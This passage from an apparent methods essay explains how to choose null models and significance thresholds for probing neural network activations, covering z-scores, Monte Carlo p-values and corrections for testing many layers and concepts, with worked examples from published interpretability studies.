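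This check is stronger evidence than the random encoders' failure, which could also mean that their averaged activations didn't identify entities well enough for the probe. The researchers had trained a separate classifier to tell whether an entity was in the input at all, and its balanced accuracy was 0.98 with the trained encoder. Repeating that task with the random encoders would have been an easy way to measure how much information about the entities those encoders preserved.

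### A ladder of nulls

Researchers can also test one finding against several nulls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this on a large scale. The study mainly examined scGPT, a transformer that was trained on gene activity in individual cells and produces a list of numbers for each gene. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of these lists. Many concerned whether the geometry could identify regulatory pairs, in which one gene's protein switches another gene on or off. Only some of the tests used trained classifiers, but all of them required choosing a baseline.

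| Null | What it scrambles | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | Which gene has which value of each feature | Overall distribution of values |
| Label permutation | Which gene pairs count as regulatory | Number of regulatory pairs |
| Rewiring | Which genes are neighbours | Number of neighbours of each gene |
| Coexpression-matched | Labels, among pairs that are similarly coexpressed and connected | Link between labels and coexpression |

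Two genes are coexpressed if they tend to be active in the same cells. The last test was a strict one, in which a result had to exceed the highest of the nulls' 95th percentiles.

About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 beat the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 survived the strict audit. Kendiukhov gives no totals for the individual nulls, but single findings show what happened between the stages.

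The distance between two genes can be measured in a straight line or by how easily a random walk through neighbouring genes gets from one to the other. In one finding, using the random-walk distance instead of the straight-line distance raised the AUC for identifying regulatory pairs by 0.017. Under the coexpression-matched null, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue data sets. About half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from coexpression, which is visible in the gene activity that scGPT receives as input.

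At least 15 hypotheses with large effects, each raising the AUC by more than 0.03, failed under stricter nulls. One measure of curvature had a positive effect in all 24 tests, with an average gain of 0.079, but failed the null comparison in all six combinations of tissue and data split.

The most robust finding came from combining the geometry with a database of which genes activate or repress others. This added 0.094 to the AUC and passed in every combination. When the AI system added more biological databases, the gain rose to as much as 0.134, but none of the nine combinations passed. The extra information overlapped with what the nulls preserved, so the null scores rose too.

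A null that is harder to beat isn't always more relevant to the claim. Kendiukhov looked for loops in the arrangement of genes, such as a ring of genes around an empty region. Compared with shuffled features, loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for the other two data sets, but compared with rewired neighbours, they were significant in none of 24 tests. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours, but rewiring the neighbours did not reliably reduce the loops, which is evidence against that conclusion. The original arrangement could also fail this test even if its loops were meaningful, because rewiring may create new loops. Two neighbours of the same gene are usually close to each other, which fills in small loops, and rewiring breaks up these clusters.

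None of the nulls used a network with random weights, though the study is about what the models learn. This matters most for the agreement between two separately trained models, scGPT and Geneformer, whose gene representations had an average correlation of 0.80 after alignment. Kendiukhov considers this agreement the strongest evidence that the geometry reflects biology, arguing that two models trained on different data would agree this closely only if the structure were biologically real. But the representations came from running both models on the same tissue data, and coexpression in those data could make even two untrained networks agree. Probing random-weight versions of both models would show how much of the 0.80 came from training.

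### When the choice matters most

The choice of null matters most when a probe can get the answer from the input through an untrained network. It matters least when the network has to learn a computation before the answer becomes readable. Splitting a probe's advantage over guessing into two parts shows why:

$$a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{guess}} = (a_{\text{trained}} - a_{\text{random}}) + (a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{guess}})$$

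Here a is accuracy. Replacing the guessing null with a random-weight null removes the second bracket. In the invented example, that bracket is 0.100 of the total 0.120, so most of the effect disappears. For the looped networks, it was at most 0.008, while the total advantage was more than 0.9 in the best cases.

This is partly true by definition, since a probe on a random network can use only the input and whatever the random layers compute from it. It is harder to decide which properties belong in which group. Random layers can compute simple combinations, such as whether "not" and "bad" both occur in a review, but they are very unlikely to follow four links through a shuffled list. Most properties that interest researchers lie between these two cases. The group can also depend on how the researcher builds the null. If the null keeps Pythia's trained embeddings, much of the model's geographical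 knowledge counts as part of the input, even though the model learned it in training.

Researchers can quickly check in advance whether a finding is likely to depend on the choice of null by training a classifier on the input alone, using word counts or other surface features. In Conneau and colleagues' task of detecting swapped words, such a classifier did about as well as a probe on an untrained network. If the classifier scores high, the finding may depend on the null. A low score is less conclusive, because a random network may combine features in ways that the simple classifier can't.

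Faille and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on 12 surface features, such as an entity's position in the input and how often it occurred. For omissions, its F-score was 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the encoder probe. When they also counted distortions, such as misspelt names and wrong numbers, the classifier scored 0.76 and the probe 0.82. The classifier and the probe were tested on different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that surface features could account for much more of the combined result than of the result for omissions alone. They tested the random encoders only on omissions, where changing the null was least likely to change the conclusion.

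## How many false positives does a z-score cutoff let through?

Once a researcher has chosen a null model and run it several times, she needs a rule for deciding whether the observed score stands out. One such rule uses the z-score, the number of null standard deviations by which the observed score exceeds the null mean:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed score} - \text{null mean}}{\text{null standard deviation}}$$

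Under the z-score rule, a result counts as an effect when z is above a fixed cutoff, often 2 or 3. The 100 and 25 null standard deviations that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports for place names are z-scores.

The binomial test also has a z-score, but its mean and standard deviation come from a formula, p and √(p(1 − p)/n). With an empirical null, the researcher measures both. In the invented example, the trained network's accuracy of 0.620 has three different z-scores:

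| Null | Null mean | Null standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, from the binomial formula | 0.500 | 0.0158 | 7.6 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.500 | 0.020 | 6.0 |
| Random weights | 0.600 | 0.012 | 1.7 |

The result's z-score is well above 3 against guessing and shuffled labels, but below 2 against random weights. The labels are clearly related to the activations, but the evidence that training helped is weak.

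The random-weight null has a smaller spread than guessing because the researcher scores every random network on the same 1,000 sentences. An easy batch of sentences raises all their scores together and adds little to the differences between them. The z-score of 1.7 therefore shows where the trained network stands among random ones on those sentences. She would have to collect other sentences to find out whether it would keep that position on them.

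If the null scores follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are known, a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time with a cutoff of 1.645 (the usual rate), 2.3% with a cutoff of 2, and 0.13% with a cutoff of 3. In practice, researchers have to estimate the mean and standard deviation, so the true rates are higher. Testing many layers or concepts requires a stricter cutoff.

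### Estimating the null from a few runs

Suppose a researcher has B independent null scores from a normal distribution with variance σ². If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same distribution. The average of the null scores has variance σ²/B, so the difference between the observed score and that average has variance σ²(1 + 1/B). She also has to estimate σ from the same B runs. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation turns a normal variable into one with a t distribution, which has heavier tails:

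$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + 1/B}} \sim t_{B-1}$$

The subscript is the number of degrees of freedom, and the tails get heavier as it falls. This formula gives the true false positive rate of any cutoff:

| Null runs (B) | Rate with z above 2 | Rate with z above 3 | Cutoff needed for a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3% | 6.1% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 2.6% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.92 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 1.77 |
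| 100 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.67 |
| Mean and spread known | 2.3% | 0.13% | 1.64 |

With five null runs, a cutoff of 2 gives about three times as many false positives as expected under a normal distribution, and a cutoff of 3 gives about 19 times as many. Most of the excess comes from error in the estimated standard deviation. Uncertainty about the mean alone would raise the rate at a cutoff of 2 from 2.3% to 3.4%. About 9% of the time, the standard deviation estimated from five runs is less than half the true value, which more than doubles every z-score.

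The correction can change whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. The z-score of 1.7 against random weights (1.67 before rounding) has a one-sided p-value of 0.048 if the null mean and standard deviation are exact. If they are estimated from 20 random networks, the p-value is 0.060. Even with 100 networks, it is just above 0.05.

The null runs also have to be independent. Ten folds of one shuffled-label run share the same shuffle, so they count as one null run. The standard deviation across those folds only measures variation within that shuffle, so it does not belong in the formula.

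### The Monte Carlo p-value

The Monte Carlo p-value, which is the one a permutation test gives, avoids the normal distribution altogether by ranking the observed score among the null scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \ge \text{observed score}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the observed score and the B null scores are exchangeable, the observed score has at most a j/(B + 1) chance of ranking in the top j, so the false positive rate can't exceed the chosen threshold. Ties count against the observed score, so they can only lower the rate.

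The added one stands for the observed score itself. Henderson and Fulcher's software has an "empirical" option that leaves it out and returns the proportion of null scores at or above the observed one. This proportion can be zero, and it gives more false positives than the threshold allows. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05, a result passes if at most one null score reaches it. When there is no effect, this happens 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. With the 10,000 shuffles used in their demonstration, the rate would be 5.01%, so the omission is harmless there.

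With B null runs, the Monte Carlo p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), however high the observed score. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 null runs, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites Phipson and Smyth's 2010 paper, *Permutation P-values should never be zero*, for this lower limit.

The guarantee holds for any B, but with few null runs, whether a borderline result passes depends heavily on which runs the researcher draws. Suppose she compares the invented accuracy of 0.620 with 99 random networks whose scores are normally distributed. On average, 4.7 of them will reach 0.620. The result passes at 0.05 if no more than four do, which happens about half the time. Drawing random weights requires no training, so for a small network she can often use 999 null runs instead.

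### Going below the floor

A z-score often seems to justify a far smaller p-value than the null runs can support. Faille and colleagues' probe for omitted entities, for example, has a z-score of 14 against their five random encoders. Three ways of turning it into a p-value give very different answers:

| Method | Assumption about the null scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal, with mean and spread known exactly | About 10⁻⁴⁴ |
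| t distribution | Normal, with mean and spread estimated from five runs | About 0.0001 |
| Monte Carlo | Exchangeable with the observed score | 1/6 |

The first two are below 1/6 only because of an assumption about how quickly the tail of the null distribution thins out in a range where none of the five encoders scored. The assumption may be reasonable, but the encoders' scores alone don't support p-values that small.

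Without any assumption about the shape, even an exactly known mean and standard deviation guarantee little. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability of a score at least z standard deviations above the mean:

$$P(\text{score} \ge \text{mean} + z\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1 + z^2}$$

Whatever the null distribution, the false positive rate is at most 20% for a z-score cutoff of 2, 10% for 3 and 2.7% for 6. Only a distribution with two possible values reaches these limits, so real null distributions give lower rates, but they are often far from normal.

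A long upper tail in the null distribution produces extra false positives. Sesodia and colleagues' shuffled-label probes may have had such a tail, if some of the 16 groups of activations got their correct labels by chance. Three correct groups would give a z-score of 2.07, and four would give 3.10. A cutoff of 2 would then let through 7.4% of null scores instead of the nominal 2.3%, and a cutoff of 3 would let through 1.5% instead of 0.13%.

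A ceiling on accuracy has the opposite effect, making the rule too strict. Wieting and Kiela's random projection scored 97.1% at identifying which word a sentence contained. If random projections varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a trained network would need 100.1% to reach a z-score of 3, so the rule could never produce a false positive or detect a real effect. Long lower tails, which cross-validation can produce in small samples, also tend to make the rule too strict, because unusually low null scores increase the standard deviation without making high scores more likely.

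Henderson and Fulcher recommend a normal approximation when the null distribution looks roughly normal, because it can give small p-values from fewer shuffles. This is a sensible way to save computation if the researcher plots the null scores first. A hundred null scores can show strong skewness or a ceiling, but they give almost no information about how often a score six standard deviations above the mean would occur.

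### Eighteen standard deviations from four reruns

Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of the gap between a z-score and a p-value. They trained no probes and instead asked whether fine-tuning (a short round of further training) changes a language model's internals by more than the difference between two runs of the same fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 900 examples of calling software functions. To describe the inside of a network, they ran 500 text passages through it and used sparse autoencoders to find features at two layers that tended to be active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest links between features. They measured the distance between two networks as the share of links, out of all those found in either network, that appeared in only one.

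For the null, they repeated the fine-tuning four times with different random seeds. The six distances between pairs of reruns were between 0.0344 and 0.0381, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The distances from the original model to the fine-tuned ones were between 0.0571 and 0.0615, and the main fine-tuned model was 17.8 null standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. (The published z-score is −17.8, because it measures similarity.)

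This null consists of reruns of a training recipe, so it tests whether a change is larger than the variation between those reruns. A null of random-weight networks would instead test whether the trained model differs from an untrained one, which nobody doubted here.

If the six distances were six independent null runs, the t correction would still give a p-value below 0.00001. But they come from only four networks, and Chen and colleagues prove that four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5. Their null hypothesis treats the original model as one more rerun, so that the five networks are exchangeable. The original model is further from each of the four reruns than any two reruns are from each other, which is the strongest result the comparison can give.

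Only one network at a time can be the odd one out. If networks A and C both were, then for any third network G, A would be further from G than C is, and C would be further from G than A is, which is impossible. Under exchangeability, the five networks are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the original model has at most a 1 in 5 chance. With k reruns, the limit is 1/(k + 1). The argument uses only the order of the distances, so the limit would be the same for a z-score of 180.

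A threshold of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and the original model was further from all of them than any two were from each other, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or 0.048. They also compared two training recipes, which required fewer runs. For the second recipe, they trained four networks with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. After equally many training steps, all four reruns of the first recipe were further from the original model than any of the DPO runs. Two groups of four separate this completely by chance in 2 of 70 possible arrangements, so the p-value is 1/35. This is evidence that the two recipes differ, although Chen and colleagues note that they thought of the test after seeing the data.

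The limit of 1/5 has the same weakness as a p-value from random-weight networks, because the original model is the starting point for every fine-tuned network and so is not really a rerun. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on the size of the change and on a replication with Llama-3.1-8B, where all four distances again exceeded those between reruns. That seems the right way to use the z-score of 17.8, which describes a large effect well but should not be converted into a probability.

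The DPO z-scores varied widely between training runs. After 60 steps, the four runs, which differed only in the random seed, were between 0.71 and 4.77 null standard deviations beyond their reruns' average distance. A researcher with just one of these runs might have found a striking effect or none.

Hardware also affected the DPO verdicts. In an earlier analysis, no DPO runs fell outside the range of the reruns after 12 training steps, two did after 29, and all four did after 60, which looked like an effect of longer training. But Chen and colleagues had computed some of the links on different types of graphics processor. When they recomputed everything on one type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. A null run has to match the observed run in details like hardware too, because a z-score can't distinguish an effect of training from an effect of the processor.

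A high z-score also doesn't support a claim that the null model doesn't test. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the top 1% of features at the later layer received 42.9% of the total weight in the network of links. Randomly reassigning the weights among the links gave about 33%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the z-score was about 20. But the figure was already 42.7% in the original model, before reinforcement learning, so the high z-score doesn't show that this training caused the concentration.

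### When the null spread is too small to measure

A z-score can be very large because the standard deviation it divides by is close to zero. Chen and colleagues also compared networks by the cosine similarity between their link weights, stored to four decimal places. Among 15 pairs of reruns, the similarity took only three values: 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991. The standard deviation was 0.000046, less than half the step between neighbouring values. The similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model was 0.9976, which an earlier draft reported as a z-score of −30.7.

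They withdrew that figure because dividing by such a small standard deviation mostly magnifies rounding error. They now compute a z-score only if the null standard deviation is larger than the increment to which the scores are rounded. When they recalculated the cosine similarities at full precision, the fine-tuned models still lay outside the range of the reruns, so the conclusion held even though the stated effect size was wrong.

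The same problem can arise with probe accuracy, which changes in steps of 1/n for n test items. With 100 items, five random networks might score 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 61%. The standard deviation is 0.45 points, so a trained network that scored 62%, one more right answer than the best random network, would have a z-score of 4. If all five had scored 60%, the z-score would be infinite. In both cases the Monte Carlo p-value is 1/6. The precision rule excludes both cases because the standard deviation is smaller than the one-point step. With the 1,000 sentences of the invented example, the step is 0.001, well below the random-weight null's standard deviation of 0.012.

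### When random labels give the larger z-score

"Z-score" can also mean a score calculated from each run's own mean and standard deviation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that using such a score as the test statistic can hide a real effect.

They looked for features that are active when a language model answers in a philosophical style. From Qwen3-1.7B, they collected 1,633 answers that contained words like "consciousness" and "reality", in response to questions such as "what fascinates you?", and 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as one for a soup recipe. For each of about 32,000 sparse-autoencoder features, they subtracted its average activation on the practical answers from its average on the philosophical ones. To rank the features, they converted each difference to a z-score by subtracting the mean difference across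 all features and dividing by the standard deviation.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times to build a null distribution. The standardised statistic was larger with random labels than with the real ones. They explain that after a shuffle, the spread across features is mostly noise from the autoencoder. The largest difference shrinks, but so does the spread it is divided by.

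In a hypothetical example, the largest difference with real labels is 30 and the standard deviation across features is 1, so the score is 30. After a shuffle, the largest difference is only 1.4, but the standard deviation is 0.04, so the score is 35. Each run's difference is divided by that run's own standard deviation, and the standard deviations differ because of the effect the test should detect.

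The solution was to use the raw differences. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55. Over the 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34. No shuffle came close to 31.55, so the Monte Carlo p-value is 1/201. The interval extends more than twice as far above the average as below it, as is common when a score is the maximum of many values, so a normal approximation would have been a poor choice.

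Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also shuffled the answers one at a time, even though they had generated 100 answers to each prompt and the prompt largely determined which group an answer belonged to. Reassigning all the answers to a prompt together would have given a wider null distribution, though a difference 22 times the null average would probably still have stood out.

### Adding a minimum effect

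With enough data, even a trivial advantage over the null will pass any z-score cutoff. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) therefore required an effect to be statistically significant and to meet a minimum size.

The researchers probed 25 language models, with 14 million to 14 billion weights, to see whether activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Their probe subtracts the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, and classifies a new sentence by whether its activations point in the direction of that difference. For each test, they fitted the probe 100 times, usually on 1,600 randomly chosen sentences, and compared the accuracies with those of probes fitted on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if its average accuracy was at least five percentage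 points above the shuffled-label average and significantly higher by a Welch t-test.

Welch's test compares two averages without assuming equal spreads. If the probe has average accuracy ā and standard deviation s over R runs, and the null has ā₀ and s₀ over R₀ runs, the test statistic is:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{a}_0}{\sqrt{s^2/R + s_0^2/R_0}}$$

The z-score rule divides the probe's advantage by the null standard deviation, which settles at a fixed value as the number of runs grows, while the denominator in Welch's test keeps shrinking. With 100 runs on each side and standard deviations of two points, Welch's denominator is 0.28 points, so an advantage of half a point gives a p-value of about 0.04. The z-score for the same advantage is only 0.25, so a single null run would beat the probe's average about 40% of the time.

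This would be valid only if each run used new data. Li and Kim fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences from a set of 2,000, so any two runs shared 1,280 training sentences on average. If they tested the probe on a different dataset, every run used the same test sentences. A researcher could do 10,000 runs instead of 100 and make almost any difference significant without collecting another sentence. The overlapping runs can give a precise estimate of the probe's average performance on these sentences, but they aren't 100 independent tests of whether it would succeed on others.

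Suppose the shuffled-label runs are independent, the runs with true labels have a correlation of 0.2, and both have the same spread. The true standard error of the difference is then 3.3 times the one in Welch's formula, and a nominal false positive rate of 5% becomes 31%. Li and Kim correct their p-values with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which accounts for the number of tests but not for the overlap between runs.

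A Monte Carlo test would avoid the problem. The researcher would average the 100 runs into a single score. She would then shuffle the labels once for the whole dataset and repeat all 100 runs to get one null score. She would do this for at least 99 shuffles. Many of the sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or so, one grammatical and one not, so each shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. With 99 shuffles, the test takes about 10,000 fits, but each fit only requires computing two averages.

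In Li and Kim's study, the five-point margin probably prevents more false positives than the t-test does. They based the margin on a well-chosen control. For some sentence pairs, they knew which word makes one sentence ungrammatical, so they probed the activations just before it, where there is nothing yet to detect. Those probes scored between 2.62 points below the null and 1.65 points above it, so the margin is about three times the largest advantage that arose by chance. Under the final rule, no model showed sensitivity at that position. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check, because they had used the same position to choose the margin.

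The false positive rate of a fixed margin depends on the size of the test set. For independent guesses on 2,000 sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy is 1.1 points, so a five-point margin is 4.5 standard deviations above chance and guessing will almost never exceed it. Some of the sets Li and Kim used for other languages have only 280 sentences. At that size, the standard deviation is 3.0 points, and guessing would exceed the margin almost 5% of the time.

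The two conditions together also don't establish that the true advantage is at least five points. If a probe scores 5.5 points above a null with a standard deviation of two points, its z-score is 2.75 and it passes both conditions, but a true advantage of three points could easily produce the same result. To show that the advantage exceeds five points, the researcher has to subtract the margin before dividing:

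$$z = \frac{\text{observed score} - \text{null mean} - 0.05}{\text{null standard deviation}}$$

For this probe, the result is 0.25. In the invented example, the trained network's 12-point advantage over shuffled labels gives a z-score of 3.5, which passes a cutoff of 3. Its two-point advantage over random weights is smaller than the margin, so that z-score is negative.

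## How must the cutoff change when many layers and concepts are tested?

A z-score cutoff that suits one test produces many false positives when applied to hundreds. Suppose a researcher probes 24 layers of a language model for 10 concepts, such as anger and honesty, which makes 240 tests. If there is nothing to find and every null distribution is normal, each test has a 2.3% chance of a z-score above 2, so she should expect about 5.5 false positives. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.6%. A cutoff of 3 lowers the expected number to 0.3 but still leaves a 28% chance of at least one.

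The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise rate at or below 5%, each of the 240 tests has to reach p = 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, which is a z-score of 3.5. The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

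The cutoff of 3.5 assumes that she knows each null mean and standard deviation exactly. If she estimates them from a few normally distributed null runs, the heavier tails of the t distribution matter much more than they did for a single test:

| Null runs | z needed for one test at 5% | z needed for 240 tests at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Mean and spread known | 1.6 | 3.5 |

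A Monte Carlo p-value from B null draws can't go below 1/(B + 1), so reaching a cutoff of 0.05/240 takes at least 4,799 draws. Fitting 240 probes for each draw means more than a million fits in total.

If the layer in the invented example were one of these 240 cases, its z-score of 6.0 against shuffled labels would still pass the cutoff. Its z-score of 1.7 against random weights would be weaker evidence than before. The best of 24 independent null scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer of an untrained network would often score above 1.7.

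### Counting the tests

The number of tests includes every comparison that could have produced a reported finding. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooling brain scans from many studies, recommends correcting for all the measurements and hypotheses in a study, as well as all the locations in the brain. For probes, the count includes the choices a researcher tries. If she tries three ways of pooling tokens and two types of probe on each of the 240 cases, she has run 1,440 tests, even if she reports only one. The same applies to an automated search like the one in Kendiukhov's study, which tested 141 hypotheses.

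The Bonferroni cutoff rises slowly, from 3.5 for 240 tests to 4.0 for 1,440, but the number of Monte Carlo draws rises in proportion to the number of tests, reaching 28,799 for 1,440 tests.

A researcher can avoid correcting the cutoff for multiple tests by choosing the layer and settings on half of the data and testing only that choice on the other half. She then runs only one test, but on half as many items.

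### The maximum-statistic method

A less wasteful approach is to compare the best result of the search with the best results of the same search on null data:

1. Run the whole search with the true labels and record all 240 scores.
2. Create one null draw, for example by shuffling the labels.
3. Repeat the whole search on that draw, including any tuning, and keep only the highest of its 240 scores.
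4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build a null distribution of highest scores.
5. Calculate the Monte Carlo p-value of the best true score against these highest scores.

The method works because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest null score passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. Controlling how often the maximum passes therefore controls the family-wise error rate. The researcher can also compare each of the other 239 true scores with the same null maxima to get a corrected p-value for every layer and concept.

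The maximum-statistic method compares the highest score from the true labels with the highest score from each shuffle. As in a single permutation test, the true labels have at most a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 shuffles when there is nothing to find, so 19 shuffles are enough to test the whole search at the 0.05 level. A Bonferroni correction would require 4,799, because a score must be shown to be extremely rare for its own layer and concept.

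Jalal-Kamali tested a probe for clarifying questions at 20 layers. At 16 of them, the p-value was 1/201, the lowest that 200 shuffles allow, but still above the Bonferroni cutoff of 1/400 (0.05/20). The maximum-statistic method could give a corrected p-value as low as 1/201 from the same number of shuffles, if each shuffle is applied to all the layers.

Using the same shuffle for every layer also lets the method account for correlation between layers. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a shuffle that happens to give a high score at one layer tends to give a high score at the next. If the scores at all 24 layers always rose and fell together, the search would amount to ten tests, and a z-score of about 2.6 would be enough. With 240 independent tests, the cutoff would be 3.5. A cutoff based on the null maxima adjusts to the actual correlation, while the Bonferroni cutoff stays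 at 3.5.

Concepts can be correlated too. If all ten use the same sentences, the researcher should keep each sentence's ten labels together when shuffling them between sentences. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, use such synchronized permutations to correct for testing several hypotheses on the same data. With a random-weight null, each random network supplies scores for all the layers and concepts at once, but it is still a problem that the trained network is not exchangeable with random ones.

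The method has long been used in brain imaging, where one scan can require many thousands of tests. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested it on recordings from normal mice. The researchers repeatedly divided the mice into two groups and compared the groups, so every difference they detected was a false positive. Permutation always controlled the family-wise error rate at the 5% level. A formula that assumed normally distributed data gave a rate of 62% when applied pixel by pixel.

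### Putting scores on the same scale

The highest raw score is a fair summary only if all the scores have similar null distributions. Suppose nine concepts have 1,000 balanced sentences each and the tenth has only 100. Under independent guessing, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the first nine concepts and 5 points for the tenth, so nearly all the highest null scores will come from the tenth. If its 24 layers are independent, the corrected threshold is about 64%, nine standard deviations above chance for the other concepts. The false positive rate is still correct, but the test will miss most real effects in the nine larger data sets.

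The mean of the null distribution can also differ between layers. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, the first layer was about 3 points more accurate than the second on parts of speech, so choosing the layer with the highest raw score would favour the first.

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, therefore recommend a statistic whose null distribution is the same for every test. For probes, the researcher can convert each score to a z-score, using the null mean and standard deviation for that layer and concept. She should include the true score in both calculations, so that she treats it exactly like the null scores. She has to calculate the standard deviation across all the draws for that layer and concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's z-scores were misleading because they divided by the spread across features within each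 draw.

Another option is to convert every score to a p-value and use the lowest p-value in each shuffle. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can lose a lot of power because Monte Carlo p-values come in steps. With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/200. In a search over 240 independent tests, about 70% of shuffles will reach that value in at least one test by chance, so even a perfect probe would have a corrected p-value of about 0.7. This option needs thousands of shuffles, much like Bonferroni.

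### A null has to search as widely as the researcher

A null can also fail because it covers a narrower search than the real one. Suppose a researcher searches 400,000 neurons for any that promote words from a programming language, and compares them with 500 random directions in the same activations. If a random direction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing her criterion, the 500 random directions will usually produce no matches, while the 400,000 neurons will produce about 40 even if they are no better than random. A null with 400,000 random directions would also produce about 40.

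Filtering the results is also part of the search, so the baseline must go through the same filter. Suppose a system reads facts from a language model's activations and keeps only those that a separate database seems to support, and 90% of the facts it keeps about people's native languages are right. If the database supports common answers too easily, a program that always guesses the same language might do nearly as well after the same filtering. That program's accuracy on the unfiltered data could be much lower, so using it as the baseline could exaggerate the system's advantage.

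### The best match between two models

Taking the best result from many layers can also create an apparent trend across models. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how much of the evidence remains after correcting for the search over layers and for the number of activations.

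This research uses similarity measures rather than probes, so no classifier learns to predict a label. One model receives images, another receives their captions, and the measures test whether the two sets of activations have a similar structure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether pairs of items that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. A more local measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common.

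Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. If all the pairs had independent, normally distributed null scores, the highest would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.4 for 1,600. Larger models would therefore look more alike even if they had nothing in common. They also tend to have more activations per layer, which raises CKA between unrelated data sets when the number of items stays the same. The number of activations affects the neighbour measure much less. For unrelated models and 1,024 items, its expected value is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however many activations there are.

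Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with the maximum-statistic method. They shuffled which caption went with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and recorded the highest similarity across all pairs of layers. From the null maxima and the observed maximum T, they found the threshold τ for significance at 5%, and rescaled the result so that τ became zero and perfect similarity remained 1:

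$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, an observed similarity of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes a corrected score of 0.29. In simulations with pure noise, the highest uncorrected CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, while the corrected score stayed stable. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score did not solve the problem. Although 19 shuffles would be enough for a valid test, Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 because thresholds and corrected scores vary too much with fewer.

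They then compared language models from three families with vision models from five, making 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity was correlated with the language model's capability:

| Similarity measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

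Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears and the local one remains. The second row supports this better than the first, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not absent. They call the remaining claim, that models converge on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Models do not seem to converge on how close those neighbours are, because a version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no significant similarity for most pairs.

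After the correction, all 204 pairs were still significantly similar at the 0.05 level, on both CKA and the neighbour measure. The correction changed the evidence that overall similarity increases with capability. Shuffling the captions can't show that training produced the similarity, for the same reason that shuffling a probe's labels can't show that a network learned the property.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

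Preventing even one false positive can be too strict for a researcher mapping where many concepts are readable. She may accept a few if they make up only a small share of the significant results. The false discovery rate is the average of this share, which is counted as zero when no results are significant.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling it in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

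$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

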